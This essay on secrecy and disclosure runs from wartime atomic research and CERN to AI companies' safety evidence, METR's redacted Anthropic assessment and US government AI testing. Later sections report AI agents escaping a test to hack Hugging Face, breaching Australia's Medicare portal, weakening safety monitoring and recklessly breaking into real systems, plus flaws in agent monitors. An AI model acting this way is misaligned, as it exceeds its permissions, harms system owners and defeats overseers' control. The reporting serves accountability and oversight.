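The physicists to whom the NSABB compared itself began worrying about publication in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged his colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, reporting that April that each split atom released several neutrons, which meant that a chain reaction might be possible. This is an early example of the unilateralist's curse, since one unwilling group was enough to defeat the plan.

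Once the war had begun, voluntary censorship worked better. In 1940, American physicists set up a committee that reviewed fission papers sent in by journals and held back the sensitive ones. Authors could still get credit later. Louis Turner wrote a paper in 1940 about using the most common form of uranium to produce a new bomb material, and the *Physical Review* published it in 1946 with the date it was first received. The system caused little resentment, probably because physicists ran it themselves and mostly agreed with its purpose.

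Secrecy may have hindered the German nuclear project. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists made their own measurement with impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the project also lacked money and political support.

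However, the lack of publications was itself a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched Western journals for reactions to his own work on fission. He found that papers on the subject had almost disappeared, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so his letter may have made little difference. But his reasoning was correct, and he could draw that conclusion only because physicists had published on fission before and then suddenly stopped.

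### How two allies fell out

British scientists were ahead of the Americans in 1941. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that Britain was unenthusiastic when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, partly because it thought it had the better science. A year later, the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, Britain could not afford even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists join. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 ended this standoff by pooling the two countries' work. Each also promised not to pass information to anyone else or use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt told no one in his government about this agreement.

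Congress then wrote a law on atomic energy without having seen what the president had promised. Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy network in Canada, the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August, made it a crime punishable by death to communicate restricted atomic data, civilian as well as military. The United States regarded the act as replacing its wartime agreements with Britain.

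According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if senators had seen the wartime agreement, "there would have been no McMahon Act". If he was right, secrecy at home destroyed cooperation abroad. But he was speaking years later to an aggrieved ally, and Congress might instead have rejected the agreement sooner if it had known. The wartime promises were an embarrassment when the Truman administration had to tell its oversight committee about them in 1947. They allowed Britain to veto an American atomic attack, and Britain was receiving half the uranium from the Congo when the American programme was short of it. The safer conclusion is that a promise known only to two leaders was unlikely to outlast them.

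In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, with the main economic ministers absent. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The US law intended to protect that monopoly had given Britain another reason to build its own bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes how the two allies then ran separate, parallel programmes. Britain tested its first weapon in October 1952.

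The law was probably not the only reason Britain built its own bomb. Britain had begun contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, eleven months before Truman signed the act. Brown concludes that Britain built the bomb partly because it distrusted the United States, but also because it feared the Soviet Union and wanted to remain a great power. With closer cooperation, Britain might have built a bomb for less money or had a share in an American one, rather than gone without.

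The Americans also had grounds for caution. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed that he had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from the programme, defected to the Soviet Union later that year. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951. Talks on restoring cooperation went into what Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, called "a deep freezer". By then the Soviet Union had used stolen information to help it build and test a bomb, so the United States was withholding some secrets from Britain that the Soviet Union already had.

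Secrecy also gave the American public a false idea of what it was protecting. Brown writes that publicity about the spies strengthened the belief that a single secret was the key to the bomb. Atomic scientists had been saying since 1945 that there was no such secret, only technical and industrial obstacles that other countries could overcome. People who believed in the secret could easily see any exchange with Britain as giving the bomb away.

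### Why the alliance recovered

Relations between the United States and Britain reached a low point in 1956, when the United States refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. They recovered quickly after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed pooling the two countries' efforts, President Eisenhower agreed, and Congress amended the law. On 3 July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defense Agreement, which allows them to exchange information about nuclear weapons. Both governments were still praising it at its sixtieth anniversary, according to the US Department of Energy's *US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement Marks 60 Years*.

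This agreement is a strong counterexample to the claim that joint projects need openness to last. The public can't read what the two countries exchange, yet the exchange has continued under governments of different parties and long after the Soviet Union collapsed. A common enemy does not fully explain this cooperation, since Britain and the United States had the same enemy between 1946 and 1957. By 1958, Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs and had knowledge to offer in return. The amended American law reflected this by reserving the most sensitive weapons information for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own.

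The United States and Britain cooperated much more closely on intelligence. In March 1946, five months before the Atomic Energy Act, they signed a secret agreement to share intercepted foreign communications. Each side got nearly everything the other collected. The agreement grew into the Five Eyes alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it survived the same spy scandals that stopped the atomic talks. The countries, the threat and the years were the same, but the partners had almost equal access to intelligence, while Britain had almost no access to American atomic information. Other differences may have contributed, such as the greater power of a bomb and Congress having no say over the intelligence agreement.

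An alliance can last and still lose public trust. The governments did not publish the 1946 intelligence agreement until 2010, and many of their citizens were outraged when Edward Snowden leaked details of the partners' surveillance in 2013, but the alliance continued. Secrecy from the public is therefore a different problem from secrecy between partners, which was the main issue in the break of 1946.

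### Geneva, 1955

Governments could also use atomic secrets diplomatically by sharing them. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for civilian purposes. In August 1955, more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States displayed a working reactor there. American, Soviet, British and French scientists presented reactor data that their governments had kept secret for a decade.

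The Geneva conference restored some of the scientific credibility that secrecy had taken away. Physicists in different countries had separately measured the basic quantities that govern how uranium splits, and when they compared their results there, the figures largely agreed. Until then, no outsider could have checked one country's results against another's. The conference also helped prepare the way for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 and still inspects civilian nuclear sites.

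The governments chose what to release, publishing a great deal about reactors and very little about bombs. Each superpower also wanted to impress the rest of the world. The sharing had drawbacks too, because civilian and military knowledge were harder to distinguish than they had seemed in 1955. The released knowledge included chemical methods for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. India later separated plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and used it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

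### Did openness keep CERN together?

Two years before the Geneva conference, European governments had founded CERN on the opposite principle to the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Hansard (1953) records that a British minister gave Parliament the same assurance about publication in July 1953. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb nine months earlier and was keeping that work secret, but joining an open laboratory did not require it to disclose everything. Article III of the convention lets members refuse to share information if they think sharing would harm their security.

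CERN has operated since 1954 and has grown from 12 member states to more than 20. The publication rule plausibly helped, because no member had to worry that another was using the laboratory to get ahead in weapons. This was important because West Germany was a founding member less than ten years after the war. The rule also gave small countries all the results, even if they could send only a few physicists.

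There are at least three other explanations for CERN's success, though, and the first is its subject. The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", mainly on high-energy particles, and this research has little direct military use. Governments gave up very little by promising to publish it, so the openness may be a result of the harmless subject rather than a separate cause of success.

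Cost is another explanation for the cooperation at CERN. Few European countries could have paid for its accelerators on their own, so a member that left would have lost access to machines it could not replace. The members divide the cost roughly in proportion to national income, using a scale they revise every three years. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

The treaty also made leaving slow. No member could give notice to withdraw during the first seven years. Since then, a member that gives notice has to stay until the end of the following financial year, one to two years later. A new government that is hostile or short of money can't stop paying immediately, and its successor may reverse the decision to leave.

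CERN had all these features from the start, so its history alone cannot show which of them mattered most. The 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States has lasted almost as long without publication of its results, so a collaboration can last without openness. Openness is also not enough to keep every member. Spain left CERN in 1969 because of the cost and returned in 1983, although the publication rule had not changed.

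The Soviet Union and its allies founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956 as a counterpart to CERN. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that the institute, like CERN, declares that its results are only for peaceful purposes. These commitments did not prevent members including Poland and the Czech Republic from leaving the institute after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, or CERN from ending its own cooperation with Russia in 2024.

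Openness therefore probably removed one source of suspicion at CERN, but members also had reasons to stay through ordinary disagreements because the machines were expensive and leaving was slow. The evidence falls well short of showing that openness alone explains why CERN has lasted so long.

### Which case does AI safety research resemble?

Like the ferret experiments, a finding about how to defeat an AI model's safeguards can help defenders and attackers in many countries at once. In both cases, if the work relies on well-known methods, a specialist may be able to reconstruct what a redacted paper leaves out. The WHO meeting also suggests that governments should set up a list of trusted readers before they need it, because the NSABB's plan failed partly for lack of one. The list could be shorter for a model that its developer hosts and can repair alone than for flu, because flu surveillance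 depended on laboratories worldwide knowing what to look for.

The quarrel with Indonesia is relevant to AI if countries contribute something that others study in secret. A government might supply test results, reports of AI-related accidents or experts who know how a model behaves in its national language. If its partners never shared what they learned from these, it would have a similar reason to stop supplying them. But it would have less power than Indonesia did if its partners could get the same information elsewhere.

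Advanced AI resembles atomic energy in its military value, its expense and the unequal position of allies. If a country's closest ally won't share what it knows about dangerous models, that country may decide to build or test more of its own. But governments owned the laboratories in the 1940s and could negotiate over what was in them, while private companies hold most of the evidence about AI. Two governments could therefore agree to share everything they know and still lack the most important findings. The need to build uranium plants also slowed other countries down for years, and AI research has no clear equivalent. Training a leading model is very expensive, but someone who steals a finished one can copy it like any other file.

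CERN is the least similar of the three to AI, because AI models earn money and have military uses, so a rule to publish everything would harm companies and governments far more than it harmed particle physicists. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have to deal with this difference. Some safety research is close to CERN's work, such as studies of how to measure a test's reliability, which tell an attacker little. Governments could put this research in an open joint laboratory and exchange hazardous findings through a separate, classified agreement. Britain did something similar in the 1950s, when it belonged to CERN and kept its weapons research secret.

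## Does withholding evidence weaken the credibility of AI companies' safety claims?

Private companies hold most of the evidence about advanced AI, so outsiders usually have to judge safety claims by what the companies choose to release. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is an unusually well-documented example, because readers know who saw the withheld evidence, roughly what it contained and why Anthropic removed it. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) call the findings significant because most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies themselves.

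### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI. If each model helps build the next, models could improve faster than safety researchers and governments can react. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself.

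Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

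Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the key evidence. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe publicly, so readers know roughly what is missing.

| METR's conclusion | What the public can examine | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Scores on an index that combines many tests | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
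| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's reasoning, with some remarks from interviews and staff polls | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other causes |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | METR's general description of what it saw | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Outsiders can debate the first conclusion in some detail. The index is Anthropic's version of one designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

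Even the redacted report gave outsiders new data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend.

The public evidence about causes is thinner. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The 80 per cent figure is METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

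The conclusion about bottlenecks matters most to a government deciding how quickly to act, and it is the one outsiders can check least. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more damaging to the assessment's scientific credibility, because another scientist might have reached a different conclusion. If the evidence had been clear, a competent and honest evaluator would probably have read it correctly, and a second reader would have added little.

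Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Other METR reports have needed much less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference, since an assessment of how quickly a company improves its models has to draw on some of its most valuable secrets.

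### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News reports such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR read. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

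When METR worked through the private figures, one of the company's main measures put the speed-up at 1.97 times. METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But it did not reveal that the guess was so close to two, or that the company thought the true figure might be higher.

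The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the same factor. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. At the start of November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She concluded from the public version on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

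Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Nobody outside the company knows whether the METR report influenced this statement. But even with redactions, the report contained enough evidence for a reader to challenge the company's earlier position.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about AI-accelerated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. An expert could find these faults by examining Anthropic's argument, but to discover the problem with the August report, METR had to compare two versions, one of which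 the public could not read.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argued in September 2026 that outside review usually depends on verifying AI companies' safety claims, but that most of these claims are too imprecise to verify. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on behavioural tests may only have learned to do well on them. So she wants outside groups to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, gathering evidence for and against them, and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

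One benefit she expects is that companies would learn from each other. Developers will need shared safety standards, and to write those standards they have to know each other's methods well enough to copy and test them. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so they mostly learn from published papers and reports, which are usually too vague. She writes that companies have tried a private exchange between laboratories and found it very difficult.

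Anthropic also expects competitors to learn from published evidence, and gives this as its reason for redacting the METR assessment. The two positions are compatible when a company can separate its methods for controlling a model from its methods for improving one. A description of how the company monitors its AI agents might help a rival become safer without making the rival's models much more capable. Evidence about how fast research is progressing, and what is slowing it, is harder to divide this way.

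Publishing the evidence would also let scientists outside the companies help write the standards. They now know far less than company employees, so they cannot contribute much. Cotra thinks they would balance safety and speed differently, because a loss of control over AI would harm them too, but they stand to gain much less than employees do from faster development.

Finally, published evidence lets readers evaluate the evaluators. A worked example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a company's safety claim has an even chance of being correct. A strict evaluator endorses 90 per cent of correct claims and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so its endorsement raises the probability that the claim is correct to

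0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

A friendlier evaluator also endorses 90 per cent of correct claims, but it endorses 60 per cent of wrong ones, so its endorsement raises the probability that a claim is correct only to 0.60. Someone who reads only the verdict cannot tell which kind of evaluator wrote it, and a company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to prefer the friendlier one.

Cotra's example of good practice is METR's report on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. METR published its methods along with its findings, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. She is judging her own organisation's work, but others could test her claim by giving outside scientists the evidence without METR's conclusions and seeing whether they reach similar ones.

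She concedes that evaluators cannot publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will insist on protecting their intellectual property. Even in the Hugging Face report, METR did not publish its prompts or code, so another team could assess the reasoning but could not repeat the analysis exactly. The November assessment partly failed to meet this standard, and METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

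### The case for a confidential reader

A company can instead let a trusted evaluator read the evidence privately and tell the public what it found. Anthropic argues that this lets outsiders hold it accountable for evidence it cannot publish. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and says they need to be experts and should not own shares in the company.

The August risk report supports this argument, because METR found the difference between the two versions only by reading the confidential one. If Anthropic had shared only what it could publish, the public would probably still believe that the company was confident of being below a factor of two. Similarly, Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment, but accepted them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation.

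His reaction also shows how much an evaluator's reputation can influence readers when its evidence is confidential. He inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish, and wrote that the report had led many people to expect faster progress. These readers apparently gave METR's judgement some weight without seeing the evidence for it. Their trust could be well placed, but they couldn't tell from the report alone.

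Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR deserves this role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

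Some details of the November assessment support this criticism. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but cancelled the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A bank could not cancel part of a supervisor's inspection. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

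On the other hand, METR disclosed all of this itself. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It also said publicly that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator under the company's influence would have been unlikely to do. Its main finding is weaker evidence of independence, because a claim of rapid progress can help a company as well as embarrass it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors might have welcomed the news, even though Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down.

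A company that picks its evaluators can avoid others. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A government-chosen evaluator would be harder to avoid if the law required companies to cooperate with it.

### Parliament asks to see the report

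British members of Parliament have tested how far Anthropic would extend confidential access. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked the company for the unredacted METR report or, if it refused, a reason for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

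Anthropic refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one general reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". She called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

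Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

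That sentence is direct evidence that withholding can reduce a company's credibility with a legislator. The redactions added to Byrne's doubts about the companies' priorities, but he did not dispute METR's findings, and the redactions did not make him think that AI was less dangerous or that METR was incompetent. In the experiment with the plane crash documents, blacked-out text similarly raised suspicion of a cover-up more than it lowered confidence in the investigation. But Byrne is one politician whose job is to demand information, and he already had concerns about AI companies.

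Anthropic's stated reason also does not fully explain its refusal, since a committee that kept the report secret would not speed up anyone's work. The company may fear a leak, which becomes more likely with each additional reader. But it did not say so in its letter, and it had already trusted METR's staff with the same information. Parliament and Anthropic could try a narrower arrangement, such as letting the committee's advisers read the report at the company's office without taking a copy. If Anthropic refused even that, its refusal would suggest that leaks were not its main concern.

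American politicians may face the same choice. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full report, which would turn a company's decision about what to share into a legal dispute.

### The Medicare breach

Late disclosure can also damage credibility. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules for AI.

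Security reasons could justify keeping such an incident from the public while engineers repair the portal, but not from the portal's owner, who has to look for stolen data and close the gap. How much of the delay was withholding depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If its staff did not notice for two months, the main problem was poor monitoring, but if they knew in June, the company left a government unable to protect its system.

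The political response does not show how much damage the delay did. An AI agent had broken into a government health system, and Australians might have demanded stricter rules even if OpenAI had reported the break-in within an hour. Still, the delay probably made voluntary reporting harder to defend, because the government could no longer assume that a company would warn it promptly.

After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, chair of the UK House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

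### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

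The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives evaluators access to secrets needs rules about how its staff share them, and a researcher could break such a rule while trying to report a real danger. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to see the investigation's findings, the rules and the messages to METR, which may contain sensitive information. As with the redacted research, people have to decide whom to believe without the evidence.

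The dismissals could also weaken confidential review, which depends on employees being frank. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 15 interviews, and Anthropic staff explained what the internal figures meant. Employees who fear losing their jobs might answer only what they are asked and leave out their doubts. An evaluator could then read every document it requested and still miss the most important problem, and its report would contain no redaction to show that something was missing.

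Whether this has happened at OpenAI is unknown. The company did not stop METR from publishing criticism after the dismissals. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working systems, but that METR had not verified this. An anonymous survey of safety staff at several companies, repeated every few months, could show whether employees had become less willing to talk to evaluators, and companies would have little basis for objecting that the answers would help their rivals.

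### Do companies get credit for openness?

AI companies have also published a lot of bad news about themselves. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

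Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company partly blamed this error, but also judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate case.

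These numbers do not show that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than Anthropic's. A company will publish more incidents if it runs more agents, searches their records more thoroughly or counts less serious behaviour. OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, possibly because its agents behaved worse in those months or because its staff examined those months more closely. To compare companies fairly, outsiders would need to know how many agent sessions each one had checked and what it counted as an incident. Without that information, a company that reports no incidents because it never looks for them would appear to have the best record.

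Some specialists do reward openness. Anthropic's 186-page August risk report disclosed that one of its safety filters had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the report means for computer security, adds that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of this alarming, but his opinion of the company improved slightly because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

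His reaction resembles those in the vaccine experiments, in which people trusted an authority more when it was open about drawbacks. But he had read the report closely and had already estimated how many mistakes a company like Anthropic would make. Someone who assumed that safety filters always work would learn from the same disclosure that one had failed for most of a year. The public may therefore react worse than specialists to the same honest report.

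Politicians seem to respond mainly to the incidents themselves. In her letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were enough and did not discuss whether OpenAI had been open about the Hugging Face attack. This is reasonable, because legislators have to prevent the next attack and candour about the last one is only part of that. A company could therefore publish its failures, gain some respect among researchers and still face stricter rules.

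None of these accounts includes measurements of public trust before and after a disclosure, so the evidence consists of what commentators, politicians and the companies wrote. Researchers could run a survey experiment that describes the Medicare breach to three groups and varies only how it became known. One group would read that OpenAI told the government within a week, another that it did so after three months, and the third that a journalist discovered the breach. If the first group trusted OpenAI no more than the others did, prompt disclosure would not have increased public trust in the company, although it would still have given the government more time to protect its data.

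Mowshowitz also made his praise conditional on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst of it, which he could not check in August. The understatement that METR found in November was far smaller than hiding a disaster, but it gave readers reason to wonder how else the two versions differed, which only people who have read both can tell them.

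## What happened when the US government stopped publishing its AI test results?

A government agency that tests AI has no model to sell, so its published results can help the public check what companies say about themselves. In the United States, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, had part of this job. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. But CAISI had published little about American models before then, and it kept publishing reports on Chinese ones.

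### Reports on Chinese models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. The older institute had worked with UK AISI on testing models before their release. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to check leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, quotes this passage in a letter to Lutnick.

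The table lists the main findings of five CAISI assessments. The first three are from before the reported halt and the last two are from after it. The finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Security weaknesses and other shortcomings |
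| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American leaders |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, and about level with an American model from December 2025 |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (tested with UK AISI) | Well behind the best models at cyberattacks, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them |

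American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison, so the halt deprived the public more of possible future reports on American models than of an established series. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST had already left one important study unpublished, an October 2024 exercise in which researchers attacked AI systems' safeguards. Security would have been a weak reason to withhold the whole study, because NIST could have published the number and types of failures without the prompts that caused them. The case also shows that NIST's reluctance to publish began well before the national-security worries of 2026.

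### The June instruction

CAISI was in trouble before it was told to stop publishing. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. In May, the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website describing the three testing agreements and gave no explanation.

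On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, which Budd (2026), a Republican senator, summarised in a letter to two White House officials. Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and another that protects civilian computer networks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, so even a model's developer might have to wait for the results.

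A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put this order into effect. The Journal's headline linked the decision to growing national-security concerns. Its report relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd and Khanna cited press reports when they wrote to the administration about the halt, so the exact wording and scope of the instruction remain uncertain.

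Nobody announced when CAISI would start publishing again. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models on 1 August, but in November the Associated Press was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing. It matters a great deal whether the stop was permanent, because a pause until the new process was ready would only have delayed the results, and agencies often need time to sort out who does what.

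### What still came out

That report was too sweeping to describe the whole period since June. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, five weeks after the Journal's story. The full 21-page version describes the benchmarks, test set-up and statistical method, so other researchers can check much of it. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. A draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

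The instruction may have covered only American models, or it may have lapsed and then returned in some form. Either explanation would fit this record better than a complete ban.

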